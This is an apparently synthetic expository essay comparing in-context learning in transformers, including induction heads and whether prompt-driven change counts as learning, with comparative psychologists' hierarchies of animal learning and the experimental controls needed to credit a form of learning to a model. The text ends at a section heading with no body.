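# In-context learning in transformers and the levels of animal learning

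## What is in-context learning, and does it count as learning?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by material in its current input, while the model's internal settings stay as training left them. For example, a chatbot given a few worked examples can answer in the same pattern. Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour across species, sort animal learning into kinds, from a worm's fading response to repeated taps up to the use of logical rules. Some of them arrange these kinds in a hierarchy in which each level requires the ones below. If in-context learning followed the same order, the hierarchy might help predict which abilities a model will show next, including abilities that matter for safety. The comparison assumes that in-context learning is learning in something like the psychologist's sense, and researchers disagree about that.

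### How a transformer processes text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large models. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction at each position in a text with the token that followed. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. In ordinary use after training, the weights do not change.

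The input does change. It includes the instructions, the examples, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output, all of which must fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens that the model can take in at once. The model has no other source of information except its weights.

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture built around an operation called attention, which amounts to retrieval from earlier tokens. At each position the model computes three vectors: a query *q* (what kind of token is relevant here), a key *k* (what kind of token this is) and a value *v* (the content to pass on). To update position *t*, it compares the query there with the key of every position up to *t*, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

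*a*(*t*, *i*) = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

output(*t*) = Σᵢ *a*(*t*, *i*) *v*ᵢ

Both sums run over the positions up to *t*, and *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. This is softmax attention. A variant called delta-rule attention keeps one memory state and corrects it using prediction error. A single attention unit is called a head. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and heads in later layers can use what heads in earlier layers retrieved. Between attention steps, most transformers also have MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

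### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

Suppose the prompt reads:

*wug red, dax blue, fep red, dax*

A capable model will continue with "blue". The words are nonsense, so the pairing has to come from the prompt, and if the colours were swapped, the answer should swap too. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a more familiar example, in which "hello" leads to "bonjour", "thank you" to "merci", and the model must complete "goodbye". That prompt is weaker evidence of new learning, because the web text that models are trained on includes plenty of French, and the examples may only indicate that translation is wanted.

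Knowledge of French comes from in-weights learning, the lasting change that training makes to a model. *Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) likens this to genetic adaptation. Knowledge in the weights can compete with information in the prompt, as *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) demonstrates with invented people and cities. The model is told in the prompt that Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg and is then asked where Cxx1h lives. The original model answers Kjheergg with near certainty. After further training on the invented names, the model prefers a different city, Kxxh. If the reported scores are log-probabilities, it gives Kxxh about 64% and Kjheergg about 16%. The further-trained model almost completely ignores the prompt for another name, Trrrrqe, but still favors the city in the prompt for Vzbiik and Mmojkr. An experimenter therefore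 cannot tell whether a correct answer came from the weights or the prompt unless the two support different answers.

Ku and colleagues measure how their models resolve such a conflict. The models see two handwritten characters with labels, then a new drawing of one of those characters. At test time, the experimenters put new, random labels in the prompt and compute the model's error against those labels and against the labels currently used in training. The score is the error against the training labels divided by the sum of both errors, so a score above one half means that the answers are closer to the prompt's labels.

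Tom Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3 popularized the term "in-context learning". According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Brown's group meant using knowledge from pretraining to infer and perform a new task from its context alone, whether from a few examples or instructions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more loosely, measuring in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The more negative the difference, the more the earlier text improves the model's predictions.

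Lampinen and colleagues widen the term further, to any task in which the best possible predictor does better when it has the earlier observations than when it has only the current one and its position in the sequence. On their account, even making a verb agree with a distant plural subject is a minimal case. They worry, with some reason, that such a broad definition may look vacuous. But the narrow usage is unsuitable for a comparison with animals because it requires labelled examples, which would exclude a worm that stops reacting to taps.

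### The induction head

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied in 34 transformers. It needs two attention heads in different layers. In the colour prompt, if each word is one token and the commas are left out, it works like this:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "blue" now carries the information that "dax" preceded it.
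2. At the final "dax", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches this record. Its attention falls on "blue", the token that followed the earlier "dax".
3. The later head copies what it has retrieved, which raises the probability of "blue" as the next token.

The circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so a table of memorised word pairs could not produce the same results. The circuit needs two layers because the search in step 2 depends on the record from step 1, which explains why Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not with one.

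Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training and fairly abruptly, just when most of the gain from context appears. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the gain shifted to that time too. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of the gain.

Literal copying cannot finish the French prompt, however, because "goodbye" has not appeared earlier. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads perform a fuzzy version of the operation, matching tokens that are similar rather than identical. This explanation still seems incomplete, since "au revoir" is not in the prompt to be copied. Ku and colleagues list other proposals, including heads that compute a representation of the whole task, and processes that resemble optimisation or Bayesian inference within a single pass through the network.

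### Small experimental transformers and large pretrained models

Much of what researchers know in detail about in-context learning comes from small transformers trained for one experiment. Ku and colleagues, for example, trained models with four layers and four heads per layer for 50,000 steps on a single kind of problem, either sine curves or labelled characters. Because experimenters choose all the training data for such a model, they can vary one feature of it at a time and be sure that a test item is new. Sometimes the models are also simple enough to allow proofs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified transformer and a minimal task that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. In the paper's experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head,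 and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

It is hard to establish that any task is new to a large pretrained model, because its training text is so vast and varied. A prompt that looks like a test of learning may closely resemble many passages in that text. The large model's skill with examples is a by-product of predicting ordinary text, whereas the small model was trained on prompts of exactly the tested form. The large model also has many more layers, and therefore more ways to reach the same answer. A success in the small model shows that a transformer can acquire some form of learning under the right training, but not that the large model has acquired it. A failure in the small model is also weak evidence about the large one. Lampinen and colleagues make the related point that training on sequences in which context helps does not guarantee any particular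 kind of generalisation.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large ones. Later work has partly closed this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which pretrained models had to predict artificial token sequences. With all induction heads disabled, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence in real language models, though only for one artificial task and for models far smaller than today's leading ones. The largest model's remaining accuracy also suggests that something besides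 induction heads contributes as size grows.

### Must learning last?

In a new session, the model no longer associates "dax" with a colour. By some standard definitions, that rules out learning. Barron, Hebets and colleagues (2015) collected definitions from several disciplines in *Embracing multiple definitions of learning*. Kimble (1961) defined learning as a "more or less permanent" change in behaviour through practice, and Domjan (2010) defined it as "an enduring change in the mechanisms of behavior".

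Many other definitions in the collection don't require the change to last. Shettleworth defined learning in 1984 as a change in behaviour with experience. Mitchell's 1997 definition for machine learning requires only that a program's performance on some class of tasks improve with experience. In-context learning meets this definition whenever more examples lead to better answers. Papaj and Prokopy, who worked in behavioural ecology, described the change as "reversible" in 1986, and in 1989 their criteria for learning included that the change wanes once the experience stops. Kolb and Whishaw's 2011 definition doesn't mention duration, but their 2014 definition specifies a "relatively permanent" change.

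Short-term habituation is a good test of these definitions, because biologists routinely call it learning and it lasts only minutes. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, crawls backwards when an experimenter taps its dish. Bozorgmehr, Ardiel and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit*, review experiments in which 40 taps, 10 or 60 seconds apart, shortened this retreat. The response returned to normal after a few minutes. An electric shock restored it at once, which ruled out fatigue. The sea slug *Aplysia* recovers about as quickly. Fischer, Jacobson and Demorest-Hayes (2014), in *Network processes involved in the mediation of short-term habituation in Aplysia*, tapped the siphon 30 times in a dissected preparation and found that neural responses were back at baseline when tested five minutes later.

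Worms can also habituate for longer. After four blocks of taps with an hour's rest between blocks, they still respond less to taps a day later. This lasting memory depends on a separate mechanism. Bozorgmehr and colleagues report that worms with a defective gene for one glutamate receptor subunit habituate normally in the short term but show no memory after 24 hours. Biologists call the two results short-term and long-term memory, and they count both as learning.

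A strict demand for permanence would therefore exclude a textbook case of learning. *Learning in Plants* (2016), a review of experiments on the sensitive plant *Mimosa*, excludes "temporary fluctuations" and requires that a learned change persist, but only "if such behavior is appropriate". If a definition allows provisos like this, or counts a few minutes as "lasting", it is hard to exclude a model whose changed behaviour persists for as long as the context does.

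Saved notes also make these definitions hard to apply. Suppose a model writes "dax means blue" to a file at the end of a session, and the software puts the file into the context the next morning. The changed behaviour can then last for years without any change to the weights. By Kimble's standard, the model and file together have learned, but by Domjan's they have not if only the weights count as the mechanism. Yet the model uses the note just as it used the original examples, and it seems odd to say the earlier session contained learning only if someone saved a file. Storage does matter for experiments, though. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) separates the contributions of training, supplied context, adaptive neural state and retained knowledge. Saved notes can become outdated, and the paper lists revising retained corrections when conditions change as an open problem.

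If learning doesn't have to be permanent, its definition needs some other restriction, because every prompt affects a model's output and not every effect of a stimulus is learning. A person who jumps at a loud bang has not thereby learned anything. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026) offer a useful restriction in *Learning*. By their definition, a system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties so that its potential behaviour changes and it reacts differently to that information. They set no minimum duration. The colour prompt seems to meet this definition, since the model responds to "dax" with "blue" after the pairs and with nothing in particular without them.

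The best argument against counting in-context change as learning is that nothing in the system changes. With its weights fixed, the model is one function from whole contexts to predictions, and "dax" after a list of pairs is just a longer input than "dax" alone. The worm, however, has to carry the effect of the taps inside its body, because the taps are gone. The argument depends on what counts as the system. If the system is only the weights, the prompt is a stimulus. But the running model does change internally, because the software normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which affect the model's response to the next one. The running model is the fairer match for an animal, whose short-term states nobody would count as part of its surroundings.

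Another doubt is how much of the change is new. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved learning guarantees for a model whose pretraining data mix many hidden tasks, and concluded that in this setting the prompt does more to identify a task than to teach one. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) accepted that in-context learning fits a mathematical definition of learning, but found in large-scale tests that it generalises to unseen tasks only to a limited extent, with uneven accuracy on tasks that are formally alike. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu et al. (2025) described it as more than memorisation of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm. These results point to limits on what models learn from a prompt, but they do not show that models learn nothing. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of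 a model that reads a truly novel definition and then uses it to answer questions correctly. It is hard to deny that such a model has learned something.

In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, the psychologist Jan De Houwer favours defining learning by changes in how a system responds to its environment, because different systems probably store information by different mechanisms. This definition is the most workable basis for comparing a transformer with a worm, but it does not make the terms of psychology and computer science interchangeable. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina point out in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* that even "instrumental learning" in psychology and "reinforcement learning" in computer science, which seem to name the same problem, differ in the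 details. To decide whether a model shows a particular kind of animal learning, one has to use the procedure that defines that kind in animals.

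## Which forms of learning does comparative psychology distinguish, and do they form a ladder?

Psychologists have ranked the kinds of animal learning several times, for different purposes. Roger Thomas of the University of Georgia wanted a measure of animal intelligence to compare with brain size. In *Evolution of Intelligence* (Thomas, 1980), he set out eight levels, from habituation up to the logical relation "if and only if", and defined each by what a learner must be able to do. These definitions make the scheme easier to apply to a language model than one based on brains or ancestry.

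Thomas preferred to ask whether an animal can learn a task at all under conditions that suit it, and to arrange the tasks so that each level demands something new. Thomas did not rely on speed of learning, because a slow learner may simply see poorly, move awkwardly or care little for the reward. Thomas (1986), in *Vertebrate Intelligence*, illustrates this problem with a 1954 maze study in which Harold Fink compared students, pigs, dogs, cats, chickens, rats, a goat, a rabbit, and 45 turtles and tortoises. All of them eventually learned the maze, but eastern painted turtles did better than the rabbit and the cats, which would be strange if the maze measured intelligence.

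### Thomas's eight levels

| Level | What the animal learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Habituation | To stop responding to a repeated stimulus that has no consequences | A worm retreats less and less from taps on its dish |
| 2. Signal learning (classical conditioning) | That one event signals another | A dog salivates at a bell that has repeatedly come before food |
| 3. Stimulus-response learning (instrumental learning) | To make a particular response because of what follows it | A rat presses a lever more often when food follows |
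| 4. Chaining | To make two or more such responses in sequence | A rat presses a lever and then climbs a pole to get food |
| 5. Concurrent discriminations | To remember several separate choices at once | A horse remembers the right choice in 20 different problems |
| 6. Class concepts | To sort new items by a shared property | A pigeon recognises trees in hundreds of different slides |
| 7. Conjunctive, disjunctive and conditional concepts | To respond to "A and B", "A or B", or "if A, then B" | A squirrel monkey chooses two different objects after seeing a heptagon, and two identical ones after a triangle |
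| 8. Biconditional concepts | To respond to "A if and only if B" | Thomas knew of no animal test by 1986 |

Vertebrates seem to differ little on the first three levels. At level 4 they may differ in how long a chain of responses they can learn, and Thomas suggested using that length to rank species whose highest level is 4. Chains of 8, 12 and 21 responses would give scores of 4.08, 4.12 and 4.21. The decimals only rank species and don't measure how much they differ.

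At level 5, an animal might learn to choose a circle over a square, then a triangle over an oval, and still get the first pair right. Bernhard Rensch counted how many such choices various species could remember. The best perch remembered four and the best trout six. A mouse remembered seven, a rat eight, a donkey thirteen, and a horse and an elephant twenty each. However, these scores are quantities, and poor eyesight or weak motivation could lower them, just as they could slow an animal in a maze. Thomas meant to use the scores only to compare species that appear unable to reach level 6.

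Level 6 requires a class concept, which an animal shows by responding correctly to items it has never met, not just by remembering past choices. The experimenter must make sure that the animal is not relying on features of particular items. With an absolute class concept, such as "tree", the animal can judge a picture by itself. A relative class concept, such as "larger" or "the odd one out", requires a comparison. For example, a ball is the odd one out when it is beside two cubes. By 1986 Thomas accepted evidence of absolute concepts in pigeons and primates, but of relative concepts only in primates. Thomas and Linda Noble had spent about two years trying to teach rats the oddity concept, by sight and by smell, but the rats stayed at chance in the critical tests.

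Level 7 adds logical relations between classes. To test "and", Thomas proposed rewarding an animal only if it chose both a straight-edged figure and a pair of unlike figures. "Or" is harder to test, because an animal rewarded for either choice may simply have learned two habits. Thomas therefore proposed making the rule depend on the background, so that the animal must choose both on white but can choose either on black.

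The evidence for "if A, then B" was better. In a 1984 experiment by Leonard Burdyn and Thomas, the shape in a central window told squirrel monkeys whether to choose the identical or the different objects. The experimenters used many different triangles and heptagons and changed the objects on every trial, so the monkeys could not rely on remembering particular items. The best monkey still chose correctly when 16 seconds passed between the shape and the choice, but could not learn the task with a 32-second delay in the 300 trials allowed. The evidence for "and" and "or" was weak. In 1980 Thomas called the only animal study of both inconclusive, because its squirrel monkeys might have memorised the rewarded items, but he cited the same study in 1986 without that objection.

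A biconditional contains two conditionals, "if A, then B" and "if B, then A", so Thomas's proposed test runs in both directions within a trial. The animal first sees a straight-edged figure and must choose a pair of identical shapes. It then sees a new identical pair and must choose a straight-edged figure. Thomas recognised that an animal might learn the two directions as separate rules, and the design does not obviously exclude this.

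### Where Thomas's order comes from

Thomas started from a list of eight types of learning by the educational psychologist Robert Gagné, who assumed that each type is a prerequisite for the next. Thomas kept four of them: signal learning, stimulus-response learning, chaining and discrimination learning. He dropped verbal associations because they work like chains and apply almost only to humans. He added habituation at the bottom and replaced Gagné's top three types (concept learning, rule learning and problem solving) with logical operations from research on human concepts. Gagné's examples of rules and problems were hard to turn into animal tasks. Thomas also claimed, more ambitiously, that all knowledge consists of these logical operations.

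Thomas called the hierarchy a first approximation and the position of habituation tentative. Gagné had already doubted whether signal learning is a prerequisite for stimulus-response learning, and Thomas left this unresolved. The order of the logical operations was also provisional. Lyle Bourne had found that people learned conjunctions in the fewest trials, followed by disjunctions, conditionals and biconditionals, though the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Thomas instead put the first three on one level, because logicians define the more complex operations in terms of the simpler ones.

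The levels therefore depend on one another in different ways. Some higher levels include lower ones by definition. A chain consists of stimulus-response links, and a biconditional consists of conditionals, so no animal could have the whole without the parts. At other steps, the order is an empirical guess. The definition of stimulus-response learning doesn't involve signals, and an animal can remember twenty separate choices without performing any chain. A level 6 ability could even produce success on a level 5 task. An animal with the concept of a tree could choose correctly in any number of pairs of pictures without memorising any of the pairs.

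### Other ways to order learning

According to Greenberg's *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology* (1995), Gregory Razran's *Mind in Evolution* (1971) described eleven levels of learning, from habituation and sensitization to thinking. Sensitization, the opposite of habituation, strengthens an existing response. Razran thought the levels evolved in this order. He proposed that associative learning, which includes classical and instrumental conditioning, evolved from habituation and sensitization, and that classical conditioning came before instrumental conditioning.

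Ginsburg and Jablonka (2007), in *The Transition to Experiencing*, agree with the first proposal and reject the second. They found no evidence of associative learning in sponges and little in cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish, but good evidence in nematodes, flatworms, molluscs, arthropods and vertebrates. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, there is also good and more direct evidence that a higher level builds on a lower one. If a shock to the tail repeatedly accompanies a light tap on the siphon, the tap alone starts to produce a stronger withdrawal. This conditioning reuses the cellular mechanisms of sensitization and adds a process that detects when the two stimuli coincide.

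Classical and instrumental conditioning, by contrast, are equally widespread among invertebrates and hard to separate outside the laboratory. Ginsburg and Jablonka mention birds that fly towards smoke because fire drives insects out of hiding. The smoke signals food, but the bird also gets food as a result of flying there. These are good reasons not to put much weight on the order of Thomas's levels 2 and 3.

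Ginsburg and Jablonka have since divided learning into three levels, which *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* summarises as non-associative, limited associative and unlimited associative learning. Limited associative learning connects simple stimuli and actions. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features of the unlimited kind:

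- The animal can learn about a compound stimulus, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a certain smell.
- The stimulus can be new to the animal, with no built-in or previously learned meaning.
- A stimulus that has acquired meaning can pass it on to another stimulus or action. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning.
- The animal can connect two events with a time gap between them, which is trace conditioning.
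- The value of a stimulus or action can change quickly when circumstances change, for example when a food loses its appeal.

Birch and colleagues argue that these features depend on one another in realistic environments, although none logically implies the others. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that most vertebrates, octopuses, squid, cuttlefish, and some arthropods, including honey bees and fruit flies, have all of them. They doubt that *Aplysia* or nematodes do. Researchers have tested the features separately but, as far as Birch and colleagues know, never together. Birch and colleagues also propose that unlimited associative learning shows that an evolved animal is conscious, but they allow that an artificial system might learn this way without being conscious.

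This scheme divides learning where Thomas saw no useful division. Second-order and trace conditioning both belong to Thomas's level 2, and Thomas thought it pointless to grade animals within the first three levels, because differences there might reflect only the animals' senses and muscles. On Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, a sea slug and a honey bee that both pass a basic conditioning test may be on opposite sides of the most important boundary in the evolution of learning. A model that passes such a test could likewise have either kind of learning.

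M. E. Bitterman, who compared fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, looked for differences in kind rather than a complete list of levels. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (1975), Bitterman calls a difference qualitative if a phenomenon characteristic of some animals does not occur in others. Bitterman had reported in 1965 that rats got faster at relearning when the rewarded option kept switching, but fish did not. Turtles behaved like rats when the options differed in position and like fish when they differed in appearance. Thomas notes that fish and reptiles later showed some improvement on both tasks, so this contrast disappeared. In Thomas's view, Bitterman's other contrasts had no obvious order.

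Some researchers start from the nervous system instead. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) proposes five major transitions in the nervous system's computational architecture, each of which made new kinds of cognition possible. This approach is attractive for comparing animals with transformers, but it orders architectures and does not establish which kinds of learning a given test will detect.

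### Learning that fits no single level

Learning sets, latent learning and social learning have no natural place among Thomas's eight levels, although he believed the levels could account for any measure of learning. An animal with a learning set solves new problems of a familiar kind faster because it has solved many before. The problems might be simple choices or conditional rules. Latent learning happens without reward and shows only when it becomes useful, as when a rat that has wandered through an empty maze later takes a short route to food. The term does not specify what the rat has learned, which could be a signal, a sequence or a map. Social learning is learning from others, and an animal can learn almost anything that way.

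Thomas could still break each case into components. A young bird that copies an adult's feeding technique has presumably learned some responses and signals. But the analysis would omit the most interesting part, that the bird learned from another bird's experience. Thomas's levels classify the content of learning much better than its source or timing.

### The objection to a scale of species

Bitterman summed up the 1965 results in a sentence beginning "As we ascend the phyletic scale". William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that no such scale exists. Their argument, as Macphail (1987) recounts it in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, is that the idea of a scale goes back to Aristotle's ladder of nature, which the theory of evolution replaced with a branching tree that has all living species at the tips of its branches. A rat did not descend from a goldfish and is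 no "higher" than one, so comparing goldfish, turtles, pigeons and rats cannot trace the evolution of intelligence.

Gary Greenberg's 1995 article defends the practice. Species can belong to the same grade, or level of organisation, without being closely related. Greenberg notes that biologists often make useful comparisons between distantly related species, for example when they test a drug's toxicity on rodents. He recommends following the work of T. C. Schneirla, who ranked animals by how far experience can change their behaviour, but admits that any such classification is partly subjective. The toxicity example is also weaker than it looks, because a drug test requires only that rodents resemble people in the relevant way, not that they rank below them.

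Macphail writes that talk of stages would be justified if intelligence always evolved by adding new devices to old ones, each device required all the earlier ones, and the same sequence occurred independently in many lineages. A living species from any lineage could then show what an earlier stage was like. Without these conditions, two species might differ in ability because they evolved along different paths, and neither would represent a stage in the other's history. Greenberg does not show that the conditions hold.

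Hodos and Campbell's objection rules out a ranking of living species, but not a ranking of abilities. Conditionals could require class concepts even if no species were higher than another. Transformers have no place on the evolutionary tree, so applying Thomas's levels to them requires no assumptions about ancestry. But it also means that evolutionary evidence, such as that from sponges and sea slugs, gives no direct reason to expect the same order in a transformer.

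### Macphail's null hypothesis

Euan Macphail doubted that there were differences in intelligence for a scale to rank. His *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) proposes the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intellect, either in kind or in degree. Humans are the exception, perhaps only because they have a specialised capacity to acquire language. The argument depends on how often an animal might fail a test because of its senses, movements or motivation rather than a lack of intelligence. Bitterman called such factors contextual variables and proposed ruling them out by repeating a test under many conditions, for example at several levels of hunger. Researchers have rarely done so because it takes so long.

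One of Bitterman's comparisons of rats and fish shows why Macphail was suspicious. Rats that had run for 256 food pellets slowed down abruptly when the reward fell to 16, and ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and that fish only connect stimuli with responses.

A later experiment by Bitterman undermined this conclusion. Goldfish first saw targets that paired a colour with a line, such as a horizontal line on red and a vertical line on green. They then learned which colour brought food, and after that which line did. They learned the second choice faster if the rewarded line had earlier appeared with the rewarded colour. The fish had therefore connected one stimulus with another, which Bitterman had said they could not do. Rats, moreover, do not always show the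 effect of a reduced reward, for example when they run down an alley for a sugar solution that becomes weaker. The difference between rats and goldfish in the original task remained, but it no longer showed that fish lack a mechanism that rats have.

Thomas argued in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, a commentary on Macphail's article, that the eight levels offered a way to refute the hypothesis. If an animal succeeds at one level and fails at the next with the same kinds of stimuli, responses and rewards, poor eyesight or lack of hunger cannot explain the failure. Thomas gave rats 300 oddity problems of five trials each. They soon beat chance on the second trial of a new problem, so they could evidently see or smell the items and wanted the food. On the first trial, when only the concept of oddity could help, they never did better than chance,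 so they had formed a learning set without learning the concept. A journal rejected the study, and Thomas suspected that other researchers had similar unpublished failures. Thomas nevertheless conceded that the published data did not refute Macphail.

Experiments on pigeons reveal a weakness in Thomas's argument. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews tests of matching, in which a bird sees a sample and must then choose the item that is the same. Pigeons that had to peck the sample at most once learned the training items but failed with new ones, while those that had to peck it 10 or 20 times succeeded with new items too. In a later study, pigeons that had to peck 20 times still failed with new items if they had trained with only two stimuli, but succeeded if they had trained with three. Two stimuli produce four possible displays,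 which a pigeon can memorise, while three produce twelve.

A pigeon that mastered the training items failed with new ones because the training let it succeed by memory alone. By Thomas's reasoning, the failure would mean that the bird lacked the concept. But success at a lower level shows only that an animal can see the stimuli and wants the reward, not that the training gave it any reason to use a higher ability. Thomas's rats could also have failed because of how they were trained.

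Colombo and Scarf conclude that non-human vertebrates differ in degree but not in kind. The difference in degree is how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions before an ability appears. Monkeys transferred the matching rule after two training stimuli and a single response to the sample, while pigeons needed more carefully arranged conditions. Their conclusion seems reasonable for the matching experiments but is less convincing for ordered lists. When monkeys that have learned to touch five items in order are tested on a pair of them, they take longer to reach the second item if other items came between the two in the original list, as though they were running through the list in their heads. Pigeons show no such delay. Colombo and Scarf show that pigeons can learn the order of the middle items under gentler test conditions, but the pigeons' correct choices do not explain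 why their timing differs from the monkeys'.

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, reach the opposite conclusion about intelligence as a whole. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can find food that has moved out of sight inside a container. Lemurs and several other mammals fail this test, although they can find food they have watched being moved. The easier task checks for contextual variables, much as Thomas recommended. Bastos and Taylor add that if these variables explained the differences between species, distant relatives should perform less alike than close ones, since they are harder to test fairly. Yet parrots resemble apes here more than lemurs do. This is the best evidence against the null hypothesis in either review, although the pigeon experiments show that passing an easier task does not rule out every contextual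 explanation.

Researchers disagree partly because they define "qualitative" differently. Bastos and Taylor call the difference between apes and lemurs quantitative, even though one group passes and the other fails. By Bitterman's definition it would be qualitative. Macphail reserved the word for a mechanism that one species has and another lacks, and Bastos and Taylor doubt that anyone has tested for such mechanisms well enough to decide. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021), an editorial on a collection that includes both reviews, overstates the agreement when it reports that virtually all the papers support the absence of qualitative differences. In *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, Zentall concedes that it may be impossible to prove Macphail's hypothesis false, because no one can be sure that every condition suited the species.

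The levels of learning could be real even if Macphail's hypothesis is right. If all vertebrates have the same abilities, comparing them cannot show which abilities can exist without the others. Macphail noted that a species with one ability but not another would be valuable evidence that the two use different mechanisms. This kind of evidence may be easier to get from language models than from animals, because researchers can examine a model at any stage of its training or disable parts of it.

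### Two claims that models can test

Ranking forms of learning as a ladder involves two separate claims, one of which is that higher levels presuppose lower ones. If this holds for models, any model that can learn a conditional rule from its context should also pass a fair test of each lower level. Lower abilities should also appear earlier in training, and disabling the mechanism of a lower level should damage the levels above it. These tests are informative only where the order is not true by definition, as with habituation before conditioning, or signal learning before response learning.

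An individual does not have to climb the levels one at a time. Bastos and Taylor describe ducklings that imprinted on a pair of identical objects soon after hatching and then preferred other identical pairs to pairs of different objects. The ducklings responded to sameness, a relative class concept, without being trained with rewards. This result is compatible with a ladder that requires only that ducks also have the lower abilities, not that each duckling practises them first.

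The other claim is that the levels differ in kind, so that no amount of lower-level learning is enough to produce a higher level. In *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, Lotem and Halpern (2025) argue instead that advanced abilities in animals can evolve through gradual adjustment of basic learning mechanisms, especially those that combine elements into larger chunks. In a transformer, a difference in kind would be plausible if disabling some attention heads stopped the model from learning conditional rules but not simple associations. If the same heads supported both, and conditional rules only required more examples or a larger model, the levels would look more like degrees of difficulty.

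## What controls are needed before a form of learning is credited to a model?

A dog that salivates at a bell may have learned that the bell signals food. Or it may just be excited because food keeps arriving, in which case any sound would have the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters use a control, a comparison condition that keeps as much of the procedure as possible but removes the relation the animal might have learned. Language models need such controls too, along with several that dogs don't need, because the models' training data includes descriptions of conditioning experiments.

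### Controls from animal experiments

In *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, Rescorla (1967) argued that all six usual controls for classical conditioning were faulty. An animal that hears only the cue, or receives only the outcome, has less experience of the other event than the main group. If an animal first hears the cue in the final test, the sound is new to it but familiar to the main group. An increasingly popular control presented both events but never close together, and Rescorla objected that this teaches the animal that the cue signals a period without the outcome. The last two controls, which put the outcome before the cue or added a second cue that never came with the outcome, had the same flaw.

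Rescorla's alternative was the truly random control, in which the cue and the outcome occur at random and independently of each other. They sometimes coincide, but the cue does not help predict the outcome. In Rescorla's view, conditioning depends on contingency, the difference between the probability of the outcome with the cue and without it.

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, tested whether pairing a tone with shock is enough to make rats fear the tone. The rats had learned to press a lever for food, and fear would make them press less. One group heard 12 two-minute tones per session and received 12 shocks at random times. A second group received only the shocks from that schedule that fell during tones, an average of 2.4 per session. A third received 2.4 shocks per session at random times. When the tone later sounded without shocks, only the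 second group pressed the lever much less. The first group had received as many shocks during the tones, on average, so pairings alone had not produced the fear.

One objection to the random control is that its chance pairings may cause some learning, and later experiments found that they can. Rescorla answered by treating the random condition as a baseline and measuring the effect of contingency as the difference from it. This works, but the difference understates the learning if the baseline group has also learned. In a prompt, the equivalent control shuffles which outcome follows which cue and leaves every word and its frequency unchanged.

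The usual control for learning from reward is a yoked control. Experimenters pair two animals at random. One gets a reward when it responds, and its partner gets the same reward at the same moment, whatever it is doing. If only the first animal starts to respond more, the reward alone cannot explain the increase. Critics have shown that random variation, such as differences in how strongly the reward affects each animal, can produce a systematic difference between the groups. With a language model, an experimenter can replay the feedback from one run in another run of the same model. This removes differences between subjects, but not chance variation between runs.

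Thomas strictly enforced the rule that an animal's success counts as evidence of a concept only if it does not depend on features of particular items. He judged published reports that rats, canaries and a cat had solved oddity problems to be inconclusive, because the experiments had not ruled out that the animals relied on such features, though he thought this perhaps unlikely.

### Morgan's canon and unsuitable tests

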